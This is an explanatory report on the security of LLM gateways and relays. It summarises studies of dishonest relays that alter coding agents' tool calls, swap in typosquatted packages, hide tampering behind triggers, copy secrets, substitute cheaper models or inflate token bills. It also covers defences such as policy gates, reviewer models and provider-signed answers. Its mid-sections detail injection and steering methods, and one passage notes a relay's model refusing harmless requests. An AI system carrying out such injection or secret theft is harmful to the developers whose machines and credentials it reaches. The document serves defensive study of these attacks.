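Waiting is risky for gateways that outsiders can reach over the internet. Wiz warns that attackers often start exploiting a flaw as soon as its fix appears in public code, so a three-day delay could leave a gateway open to the command-injection attack. PyPI's answer is to exempt security fixes from the waiting period, which some update tools do by default. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on someone correctly identifying the urgent fixes.

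Outbound limits suit gateways because a gateway needs to contact only a few providers and internal tools. If its firewall blocks every other address, malware can't send stolen keys to a server whose name resembles LiteLLM's. The same rule would have stopped the honeypot intruders from downloading their mining program. It would not have stopped someone with the default master key from using the models, since the answers come back through the gateway's normal connection. Some intruders also received the output of their commands in the gateway's replies, which a limit on new outbound connections does not block. Developers' laptops are harder to protect this way because people use them to visit many sites.

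Both LiteLLM compromises depended on a leak that someone had already noticed. Aqua knew about the theft from Trivy almost three weeks before the attackers returned, and LiteLLM had known for months that its master key had leaked. If an organisation replaces most of the exposed credentials but leaves one working, an intruder may be able to use it to read the replacements. Aqua concluded in its review that this might have happened. Organisations therefore have to revoke all the old credentials before they issue new ones. Those that installed the October release also had to act fast, because the attacker was testing stolen credentials less than three hours after PyPI withdrew it.

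### Would it be safer to scatter the keys?

A defender of gateways can object that the alternative is no safer, because without a gateway each application needs its own access to the providers. Suppose a company has 50 applications that all contain a copy of the same provider key, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

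The objection is right in this case, because a key held only in the gateway would still be safer there even if the gateway had a 20% chance of a breach, ten times that of any one application.

The case for a gateway is weaker if each application has a separate key with its own spending cap. If a company has 50 such applications, each with a 2% chance of leaking its key in a given year, it should expect to lose 50 × 0.02 = 1 key a year. If a gateway holds all 50 keys and has a 20% chance of a breach each year, the expected loss is 0.20 × 50 = 10 keys a year. At a 2% chance, the expected loss would be the same as with separate keys, but the company would lose all 50 at once in a rare breach instead of losing single keys more often. The comparison therefore depends on how well the company protects the gateway, which attracts more attention from attackers than an ordinary application.

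The calculation also overstates how independent scattered keys are. If all 50 applications use the LiteLLM library and install the newest version automatically, one malicious release can reach every key on the same day. In March, the malware could take keys from any developer's machine that had installed the package, but customers using the official gateway image were safe. After a breach, a company with a gateway can replace its provider keys in one place, instead of having to find every copy across 50 applications. The attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM both succeeded because someone left one credential working.

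A company can limit both risks by running a separate gateway for each department, with its own provider keys, budget and cloud permissions. An intruder who breaks into one then gets only that department's keys. However, the company has more servers to maintain, and a flaw in the gateway software would affect each gateway until the company updated it.

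## What can a dishonest proxy do to the traffic it carries?

A relay's operator can do everything an intruder in a gateway can, without breaking in. Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of this risk in April 2026. Their threat model places a dishonest relay between an agent and the provider. A relay can also cheat its customers by substituting a cheaper model or inflating the bill, but the attacks in the threat model target the customer's machine and secrets.

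### Four attacks

In payload injection, the relay changes a tool call after the model produces it. For example, if the tool call downloads and runs an installer, the relay can replace the download address with an attacker's.

In dependency-targeted injection, the relay changes the name of a software package in an install command. Liu and colleagues give the example of "requests", a popular Python package, which the relay changes to "reqeusts". The attacker has already registered a malicious package under the misspelt name. The command still downloads from the usual public site, so a filter that checks only addresses lets it through. The malicious package stays on the machine after the customer stops using the relay.

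Conditional delivery means the relay behaves honestly until a chosen condition is met. The condition can be a particular tool, a keyword, a time of day, a number of requests, or a sign of who the user is and how they work.

The fourth attack is to copy secrets and change nothing. An agent that reads a configuration file sends the contents, including any passwords or keys, to the model in its next request. Many keys begin with a standard prefix, so the relay can find them with a simple text search, as the commentary *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) explains. The customer can't see this copying because the relay has to read the same text to forward it.

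### Why an altered tool call looks valid

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a folder for invoices. The model produces the first line below, and the relay delivers the second:

```
{"tool": "run_command", "command": "mkdir invoices"}
{"tool": "run_command", "command": "mkdir pictures"}
```

The agent checks that the text is in the correct format, that it has a tool called "run_command", and that the command is text. Both lines pass all three checks, so the agent creates a folder called "pictures". Nothing in the second line shows that the model wrote something else. The encryption is also valid, because it protects the line only after the line leaves the relay.

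When the agent sends the conversation back with its next request, the relay could change "pictures" back to "invoices" before forwarding it. The change would then not appear in the model's input or the provider's logs. A user would soon notice a wrong folder name, but could easily miss one misspelt package among forty commands.

Liu and colleagues built a research proxy called Mine to test the attacks on four agents: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. They sent 1,000 requests through each agent for each attack. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), which summarises the full paper, the altered calls arrived in a valid format in 100% of the payload injections and 99.6% of the package swaps. None of the agents checked whether the answer matched the model's output. The percentages measure only whether the calls arrived in a valid format, so a permission prompt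 or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach) might still have stopped some of them.

Faults, as well as attacks, can alter tool calls. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined ten agent harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and found that faults in all ten changed some calls on the way to the tool. These faults were hard to trace. From the agent's own record of calls and results, the model seemed responsible for 95.1% of failures in real use, although the path to the tool had caused more than half. A relay's customer could similarly blame the model for a command that the relay had inserted.

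### What 428 relays did

To test whether relays carry out such attacks, Liu and colleagues opened an account with each of the 28 paid and 400 free relays in their sample. They ran a sandboxed coding agent through each relay and gave it random tasks that involved running commands, installing software and changing files. The agent carried out every tool call it received while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or package with one controlled by an attacker.

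The researchers also sent canary credentials through the relays. These were working Amazon cloud keys that nobody had a legitimate reason to use, so any later use showed that someone had copied them. They planted the key to a cryptocurrency wallet for the same purpose.

| Result | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Relay injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Relay hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
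| Someone used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two relays with triggers are among the eight free relays that injected code. *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* (Cimpanu, 2026) adds up the overlapping rows, so its total for malicious relays is too high. One of the two relays with triggers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only if the agent was running them without human approval and the project used the Rust or Go programming language. The wallet held less than $50.

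The evidence on stolen credentials is less direct than the evidence on injected code. As *The Cost of Proxies* points out, the researchers knew that a credential had passed through a relay and that someone later used it. The thief could have been the operator of that relay, the operator of another relay further along the chain, or an intruder in either one's systems. The customer loses the credential in every case, but the operators of the 17 relays were not necessarily all dishonest.

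Nine of the 428 relays (2.1%) injected code, but the sample doesn't represent all relays. Most of it came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free relays ran on two open-source templates. The study left out company gateways and invitation-only services, and it did not test large aggregators such as OpenRouter. Only 28 of the relays were paid, and one of those was malicious. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, so the data can't show whether paid relays are safer than free ones.

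The count could also be too low, because a relay may have had triggers that the tests never set off. A customer testing a relay has the same problem. Ten test requests would not expose a relay that starts tampering only after 50. If a relay altered one answer in 1,000 at random, 100 test requests would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it.

Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injection in 3,332 answers from the 20 relays they tested. This is reassuring about ordinary requests but doesn't contradict the earlier study. Their relays came from a different part of the market, with English-language websites and payment by card or PayPal. The requests were separate questions about code and software setup, without planted credentials or long agent sessions, and the researchers didn't run any returned commands. A relay that tampers only when an agent is working without approval would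 not have been triggered. Wu and colleagues warn against combining their rates with those from agent studies.

The researchers did find that four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, and the cause is unknown. The client can easily handle such calls by rejecting any that use tools it did not allow.

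### Honest relays with unsafe suppliers

An honest relay can expose its customers if it buys access from a dishonest or insecure one. Liu and colleagues describe a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao. That reseller gets its access from a larger reseller, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company running the model. The developer chose only the Taobao reseller. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that one compromised relay can change a tool call without the others detecting it.

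In the first of two experiments, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that relay operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven Codex sessions. They could not always tell whether the key was being used by a relay operator, someone further along a chain or an unrelated person. The experiment shows that the owner of a shared key can see strangers' work, but it is weaker evidence of how often relays use leaked keys.

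The second experiment gives better evidence about relays. The researchers set up decoy relays with known security flaws on 20 domains, and more with weak passwords on 20 network addresses. The decoys received over 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, many of them probably automated scans. Later, working relay services began sending their customers' traffic through the decoys. They handled about 2 billion billed tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and answers. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and it exposed 99 credentials.

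The people in these sessions had not chosen the decoys and could not have known that their work passed through them. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers, but a malicious operator could have kept everything and inserted commands into any of the 440 sessions.

In 401 of those sessions, or 91%, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, a setting that users call "YOLO mode". An attacker could have attacked these sessions with a simple change to a command, without needing a trigger. The figure describes people whose traffic reached insecure relays, so it may not hold for Codex users in general.

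### Do coding agents carry out the altered commands?

Fu and colleagues studied this question in July 2026 by recording coding agents working normally on three real bug reports, then replaying the model's answers through a test proxy that inserted one malicious tool call at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 for each of four aims: running malicious code, adding bugs to the project, stealing private data, and installing or introducing compromised software. Most of the calls were commands, and the rest created or edited files.

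The proxy inserted each call in four ways, which differ in how easily a reader might notice the change:

- It replaced the model's whole answer with the malicious call.
- It kept the answer and added the malicious call at the end.
- It inserted the call and had a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
- It generated a new answer that led to the malicious call from the start.

For the last method, the proxy ran the model twice in parallel. One copy saw only the user's task, and the other also saw the original answer, the malicious call and an instruction to include it. The proxy chose each token from a mixture of the two sets of probabilities:

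*P*(token) = 0.75 × *P*steered(token) + 0.25 × *P*clean(token)

If the steered copy gives a token a probability of 90% and the clean copy gives it 2%, the mixture gives it 68%. The resulting text reads smoothly, with no visible join between the original and inserted parts. The method works only if the proxy can read the model's token probabilities, as it can when it runs an openly available model itself.

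Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode in their most permissive modes, with 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and method. The agents blocked none of the malicious calls in these 19,200 runs.

Stricter built-in settings didn't help either. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading files, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, so it has no effect on a tool call that the proxy adds after the model has answered. Some agents can have a second model review each action, but the review requests went through the same proxy, which could tamper with them too. The study left out modes in which a person approves every command, so it doesn't show how many of the added calls a careful user would have refused.

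Changing the model did not change the blocking rate. With Claude Code connected to four Chinese models, the insertions lowered the share of tasks completed by 0.9 percentage points for two models and by about 7.3 points for the other two. A user who checks only whether the bug is fixed would therefore often see nothing wrong. In one run, an agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code. In the fourth round, the proxy inserted a command to download a script from the internet and run it. The agent ran the command without triggering a review, then continued fixing the bug.

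The researchers tested only three tasks and designed the malicious calls themselves, so the exact rate could differ elsewhere, especially under tighter controls. But the result doesn't depend much on the task, because none of these agents can compare the answer it receives with the one the model produced. Xie and colleagues add that the harm depends on what the agent's tools can reach, which makes coding agents the most serious case.

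### Defences on the customer's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. The first is a fail-closed policy gate, which blocks any command that downloads from an address, or installs a package, that is not on an approved list. The second is anomaly screening, which scores each tool call for suspicious features such as risky command patterns or unusually random text. The third is an append-only log, which records every request and answer in a file whose earlier entries nobody can change.

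| Defence | Payload injections caught | Package swaps caught | Conditional attacks caught | Harmless commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | No result | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | None, records only | None, records only | None, records only | None |

The gate's excellent results come from a test that favored it. The researchers generated the attacks with their own scripts, using the kinds of unapproved addresses or packages that the gate looks for. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the gate, the gate failed every time. Such an attacker can host the malicious file on an approved site, or first place a script on the machine and later run it with a harmless-looking command. The gate also needs its list of packages, because checking only addresses would miss the package swaps.

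Fu and colleagues tried a similar list on their more varied attacks, and it blocked only 31% to 44% of them across the four ways of inserting a call. A list of addresses and packages can't detect a deliberate bug in a new file, for example. Fu and colleagues also tested four language models as reviewers, which the client contacted directly so that the proxy could not interfere.

| Check before Claude Code acts | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls among all those blocked |
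|---|---|---|
| List of approved addresses and packages | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The last columns of the two tables measure different things. Liu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1%, because their gate stopped 10 of 1,000 harmless commands. Fu and colleagues report the share of blocked calls that were harmless, which depends on how many attacks the test included. In one test, their list stopped 231 harmless calls and 419 malicious ones, so 35.5% of the blocked calls were harmless. That share would be much higher in normal use, where attacks are rare.

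Qwen was the best reviewer overall, but it let through about half the attacks when the proxy kept or reworked the model's answer. Scores were low partly because edits to existing files never triggered a review in these tests. These edits made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so even a perfect reviewer could have stopped at most 88%.

People also switch off defences that raise too many false alarms. For an agent that runs 200 harmless commands a day, the gate would raise about two false alarms and anomaly screening about 13. Adjusting the screening to flag only 1% of harmless commands cuts its detection rate to 43.5% for payload injections and almost zero for package swaps. Anomaly screening is therefore more useful for choosing which commands a person should look at first than for blocking commands.

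A gate can also fail because of how the customer installs it. In Claude Code, customers usually install it as a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that if the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code sends the call through the normal permission steps instead of blocking it, and in a session without human approval the call runs. A typo in the hook's file path disables the gate without warning. The customer should therefore test that the hook blocks a forbidden command.

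The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it can show which sessions used a particular relay and which secrets they sent. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so 200 entries a day would need only 92 megabytes a year. The customer has to store the log where the relay can't reach it, and should remove secrets from requests before saving them, because an attacker could otherwise steal the secrets from the log.

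### Why the client cannot settle the matter

All these defences check whether a command looks dangerous, not whether the model wrote it. Suppose the agent receives a command to create a folder called "pictures". The model may have written that command, or it may have written "invoices" and a dishonest relay changed it. The agent receives the same text in both cases, so no test that uses only this text can tell them apart, even with a better classifier.

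A client could check an answer by sending the same request by another route, but model output is partly random, so two unaltered answers often differ. It could also compare its log with the provider's copy of the answer. But the provider may not have kept a copy, and the customer has no right to see one because the account belongs to the relay or one of its suppliers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the provider would have to sign its answers for clients to detect changes. Alternatively, a relay could run in an enclave, an area of a processor that the relay's operator can't read or alter.

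Signed answers would not stop a relay from copying secrets, because the relay reads the request before the provider answers it. Customers who have to use a relay can reduce the damage by keeping passwords and keys out of files the agent reads, running the agent in a sandbox and approving its commands themselves. If they later distrust the relay, they have to replace every credential that passed through it, since they cannot tell which ones it copied.

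## How can a customer tell whether a relay delivers the model it sells?

A relay can cheat its customers by charging for an expensive model and sending their requests to a cheaper one. In September 2026, a million output tokens cost $20 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.15 from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI publishes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which another model answers every request, from dilution, in which it answers only some. Either can result from deliberate misrepresentation, an attempt to control costs or a configuration mistake.

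### Why the model's name proves nothing

Each response has a field for the model's name, but the relay controls the response and can put any name there. One relay that Wu and colleagues tested gave a dated version name for GPT-6 Astra in 101 of 185 responses and an undated one in the rest. The customer could not tell whether the relay used two suppliers or labelled its responses inconsistently.

A customer can't reliably identify a model by asking it, because a relay can add a hidden instruction such as "You are Claude Opus 5" to each request, and a cheap model will usually repeat it. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan et al., 2026) leaves such questions out of its tests for this reason. It is more useful to test for behaviour that a cheaper model does not easily reproduce.

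### Fingerprints in the answers

When asked to pick a number at random, models pick some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are differs between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this to build a test of five questions, each asking for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They put each question to the official service 1,000 times and to the suspect service 50 times, then compared how often each option came up.

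As an illustration, suppose the official model picks 7 in 800 of 1,000 answers, and the relay picks it in 25 of 50. If both ran the same model, the best estimate of its preference for 7 would be 825/1,050, or 78.6%, and the relay should have picked it about 39 times. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the gaps between the observed and expected counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

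Here the sum covers four counts (7 and "any other number" at each service) and comes to about 25.5. If the models were the same, the probability of getting a sum at least this large by chance, called the question's *p*-value, would be less than one in a million.

Some questions separate two models well and others hardly at all, so the test has to combine the five *p*-values without letting the weak questions hide the evidence from the strong ones. It converts each *p*-value into tan(π(0.5 − *p*)), averages the results and converts the average back into a *p*-value. If one question has a *p*-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005, whereas a plain average would be 0.4.

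Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of selling one of 16 models under another's name, and the average combined *p*-value was below 0.005 in every case. For the four models they priced, an audit of 250 requests cost at most five cents, plus up to 96 cents to record the official answers once. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show whether any relay on the market is honest.

The method can reject a genuine model because instructions and settings also change a model's habits. With DeepSeek Flash, an instruction to answer in lowercase or in a structured format made the test reject the genuine model in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected, but even minor changes led to rejection in up to 31% of audits. A rejection therefore shows that the relay's service differs from the official one, but a different model is only one possible reason.

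Lin and colleagues used longer answers, asking 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography and requiring the model to set out its reasoning in a fixed format. They trained classifiers on features such as the number of steps and whether the answer was correct, then tested ten commercial relays, which they call gateways. Nine of the relays sold GPT-5. The classifiers recognised between 13% and 97% of their answers as GPT-5's, depending on the relay, compared with 97% on OpenAI's own service. A figure as low as 13% makes substitution a serious possibility, but it does not show which model replaced GPT-5 or who chose it.

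Researchers also used 25-turn conversations to test whether the model could use information the user had given earlier. The official GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five runs, while one relay's version passed in only one. The relay may have used a weaker model or cut early turns from the conversation to save tokens. An audit of short questions would miss such cuts.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

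*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which that model keeps answering the same way while other models give different answers. Common questions don't distinguish models because most can answer them, and no model answers very obscure ones consistently. The model's answer doesn't have to be right. If a college opened in 1852 but the official model always answers 1847, a relay that also answers 1847 is more likely to be running that model than one that gives the correct date.

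The auditor asks the official service to propose obscure numerical facts, asks about each one under different prompts and settings, and keeps those with stable answers. The auditor then asks about these facts again to measure how often the official service contradicts itself. Because this measurement is uncertain, the auditor allows the relay a somewhat higher rate, and flags the relay only if its rate exceeds that allowance by more than chance would explain.

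In a check of four models, each official service repeated its recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Across 16 models, the method detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price class and raised no false alarms on the 16 honest services. Fang and colleagues also ran 30 trials in which the right model answered under various role instructions, levels of randomness and added documents. Their method raised no false alarms, while four rival methods raised between 6 and 29. They chose the conditions for this comparison themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

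They then tested 28 model offerings on six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of them Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, they flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

This price comparison is more direct evidence of intent than an isolated flag. A platform that sells two versions of the same model presumably knows it supplies them differently, but it may not know that the cheaper supplier has swapped the model or changed its instructions.

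### When only some requests are swapped

Dilution is harder to detect than substitution. As an illustration, suppose the real model answers 90% of a chosen set of questions correctly and the substitute answers 30%. If the relay sends a fraction *f* of requests to the substitute, its expected accuracy is

0.9(1 − *f*) + 0.3*f* = 0.9 − 0.6*f*.

The customer puts 200 questions to each service and compares the scores. If the relay's accuracy is *a*, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

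√[(0.9 × 0.1 + *a*(1 − *a*)) / 200].

| Share of requests swapped | Relay's accuracy | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 18 points | 3.8 points | 4.7 |
| 10% | 84% | 6 points | 3.4 points | 1.8 |

A gap of 4.7 standard errors almost never happens by chance. A gap of 1.8 or more, in either direction, happens about 7% of the time between two identical services, so it would be unfair to accuse a relay on that basis. If a relay swaps 10% of requests, the customer would need to ask each service about 560 questions for the gap to reach three standard errors. If the substitute costs a tenth as much as the real model, such a relay cuts its model costs by 9% and would often go undetected in a test with 200 questions.

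In simulations with real answers, a budget substitute was generally easier to detect. Fang and colleagues could detect dilution 95% of the time once the relay sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar class. Miao and colleagues can also estimate the share of requests swapped. When half were swapped, their estimate was typically off by about six percentage points after 250 requests.

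These calculations assume that the relay swaps requests at random. A relay that recognises the test questions can send them to the real model and everything else to the substitute, so the customer will measure no dilution. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions for each audit, as Fang and colleagues' method allows.

### The audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reports the first systematic audit of "shadow APIs", its term for relays that sell proprietary models in regions the provider does not serve, without documenting where they get their access. The researchers searched the public code behind research papers and found 17 such services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Fifteen of the 17 services did not make clear who operated them, and four of the 17 later shut down. If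 a relay swapped the model, the results of a paper that used it may describe a different model from the one the paper names.

The researchers tested eight models on each of three services, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers differed from the official ones by an unusually large amount.

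Some of these mismatches are convincing because independent evidence supports them. At one relay, the model sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched the company's non-reasoning model, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition was also 39 percentage points below the official service's.

Other LLMmap results are puzzling. At two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its mathematics score fell by only 2 to 8 points, much less than a model of that size should lose. LLMmap chooses only among the models in its database, so the relays may have been running something else, perhaps GPT-5 with different instructions. At another relay, the model sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, a substitution that would be unlikely to save money.

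In a controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap wrongly failed 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, a test of 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. However, Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly failed 5 of 16 honest services in one test, and 19 of 30 trials in the test with changed settings. If relays often add their own instructions, some of the 11 endpoints that failed may have been using the model they advertised. The 45.83% failure rate (11 of 24) is best read as the share of endpoints whose answers looked like another model's.

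The largest drop in accuracy occurred on a type of endpoint that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays served the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The relays' nearly identical scores suggest a common cause, but that cause could also have been a shared supplier.

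Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for cases where a relay sells one model but the fingerprint matches another. They state that the term does not establish the operator's intent, but the wording is unfortunate because most readers will take "deceptive" to mean deliberate.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues compared answers from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the 20 relays they studied with answers from the official services. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and flagged a relay if its accuracy on either model differed from the official service's by more than their statistical rule allowed.

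Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged at least that much. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.07). A link between low prices and worse answers is plausible, but this sample does not establish it. A stricter way of counting flags gave *p* = 0.02, but they rightly warn that this is not stronger evidence, because they added that analysis after the first one had missed the usual 0.05 threshold. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy, though with only 24 endpoints they could easily have missed one.

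The relays were flagged for very different problems. Two cheap relays answered only 41% to 42% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with at least 99% for the official service. A third relay was flagged because Astra scored 94% instead of 99%. The statistical test treats five attempts at one question as if they were five separate questions, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are.

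The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven results changed. Five combinations lost their flag and two gained one, while nine were flagged both times and 19 were never flagged. Three of the five lost flags involved gaps of less than nine points, which may have been due to chance.

One of the new flags is harder to dismiss. A relay that charged the official price matched Astra's accuracy in the first round but fell 25 points short in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the prize had not yet been awarded. Dilution with an older model would produce this pattern. The other new flag was for refusals. The relay's version of Opus refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official version refused one. These results don't show what the operator did, but they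 do show that a relay can pass a test and fail it weeks later.

A relay that the test doesn't flag may still be sending some requests to a different model. In simulations, the test always detected Claude Haiku 4.5 when it answered a quarter of the requests meant for Astra. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model with more recent knowledge than Astra, answered a quarter of the requests, the test detected it only 4% of the time. This rose to 78% when Luna answered half.

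Accuracy tests don't cover other content that a relay returns with an answer, such as tool calls. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls after the request had forbidden them, and 24 of these came from one relay. All 30 named a dummy tool that the researchers had listed but never used. A fifth relay returned two web-search calls although the request had offered no tools. Tampering and mistakes in translating between API formats could explain such calls equally well, so the calls are poor evidence of bad intent.

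The researchers confirmed no injected code in 3,332 answers, although Liu and colleagues had caught nine of 428 relays injecting it. The small number of relays the researchers tested helps explain the difference. If 2.1% of relays inject code, a random group of 20 has about a 65% chance (0.979²⁰) of containing none of them. Such simple requests might also have failed to trigger a relay that injects code.

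### Extra tokens on the bill

A relay can also deliver the right model but overcharge for it. The bill is the token count multiplied by the price, and the relay reports the count. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and the official services and found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens per request. For one short Astra question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400 each.

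The three relays each reported 4,224 cached tokens, which would fit a long hidden instruction added to every request, but a customer could not tell this from invented numbers. The relay with the largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens per Opus request, gave answers that read like a coding tool's, so it may have added that tool's instructions to each question. This could also explain why it answered only 78% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 97% through the official service.

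Six relays let customers check their balance automatically, and the charges at all six matched the reported tokens and listed prices to the cent. Only one of the six was among the five relays with large surpluses, so it is the only one known to have billed for the extra tokens. At its prices, the extra tokens raised the input charge for the short Astra question 17-fold, from about $0.00005 to $0.0009. Few customers would notice a charge of less than a tenth of a cent without an official count for comparison.

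Lin and colleagues multiplied each relay's own token count by its published price for GPT-4o and found that two of the ten relays had charged more than the result. One overcharged by 7.6%, and the other by 62.8%, charging $11.09 instead of $6.81. Seven of the ten also recorded no cached input, which OpenAI's own service discounts.

The 62.8% overcharge is the clearest breach in any of these studies because it contradicts the relay's own figures and doesn't depend on guessing which model ran, though it could still be a billing error. Comparing charges with the relay's own figures would not have caught the relay that billed for extra tokens, because its charges matched its reports. Customers need to check both the arithmetic and the token count.

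### What a failed test says about the seller

An honest relay can fail these tests in several ways. It may add instructions for safety or formatting, or search the web before answering. If it caches answers, an auditor who asks for a random number 50 times may get the same number every time, a pattern very different from the official model's. Some relays disclose that they switch to another model when the first is overloaded, and a customer who accepted those terms has not been cheated. The relay may also have bought its access from another relay that swapped the model without telling it.

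A dishonest relay can also pass. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that researchers have fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A weaker model that succeeds on a few known questions still lacks the stronger one's abilities, so difficult tasks from the customer's own work remain a useful check. But these tasks take longer to mark, and the relay's operator can choose a substitute model that does well enough on most of them.

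All the main tests also need answers from the official service, but many people use relays because they can't access it. Testing websites now offer to check relays for them, and some sellers display badges that say "model verification passed". Wu and colleagues found no validation data or false-alarm rates in these websites' public descriptions that would justify treating the sites' scores as proof of a model's identity.

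A customer without official access can still test a relay every week with a private set of work questions that have known answers. A sudden drop in accuracy is a good reason to leave the relay, whatever the cause. Accusing the operator of fraud requires stronger evidence, such as routing records showing that it deliberately swapped models, which customers normally can't access.

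## Can a proxy be verified instead of trusted?

Testing a proxy from outside gives a customer statistical evidence of its past behavior. Two methods would instead let the customer's software check every exchange. The provider could sign its answers so that no proxy could change them unnoticed. Alternatively, the proxy could handle its traffic inside an enclave, which its operator cannot access, and prove to the customer which program is running there.

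### Answers signed by the provider

*When Alignment Isn't Enough* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes sign-c, a signing system for agents. A program beside the model signs each answer with a private key, and another on the customer's machine checks the signature with the matching public key before the agent acts.

Signing the whole answer would cause false alarms, because honest proxies often reorder fields or change the spacing. Luo and colleagues therefore sign only what determines the agent's actions: the tool calls, in order, and the model's reason for stopping. The signed record is

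*b* = (session, turn, H(request), H(tool calls and stop reason)).

H is a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint also used to identify software packages. In the earlier example, the model's call names a folder "invoices" and the relay changes the name to "pictures". The customer's program computes the hash of the "pictures" call, finds that it differs from the signed hash, and rejects the answer. The session and turn numbers prevent the relay from reusing an old signed answer, and the hash of the request ties the answer to what the customer asked.

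A relay could also remove the signature, which would work if the customer's program accepts unsigned answers. To prevent this, the program must already have the provider's public key and the information that the provider signs every answer. It can fetch both directly from the provider's website. If all its traffic has to go through the relay, both can be included with the program when the customer installs it. The relay can still refuse to forward an answer, but the customer will notice. The protection fails if the relay's operator also supplies the program, because the operator could put its own key in it.

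In one test, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The relay changed one function name in the model's edit, from "conditional_escape" to "mark_safe", so that the website would run malicious code a visitor typed in. All the project's unit tests still passed. With sign-c on, the customer's program rejected the edit.

Luo and colleagues replayed 411 altered answers from coding tasks, and sign-c rejected all of them. It also accepted all 694 honest answers in another test, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The system added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that typically took almost 18 seconds. The researchers ran the signing program themselves on New API, so the tests show that the method works but not how it would perform on a provider's servers.

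Streaming makes the check harder, because an agent may carry out a tool call before the rest of the answer arrives. Luo and colleagues did not test whether their signatures survive when a proxy regroups the pieces of a stream. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a chain of hashes, shown here in simplified form:

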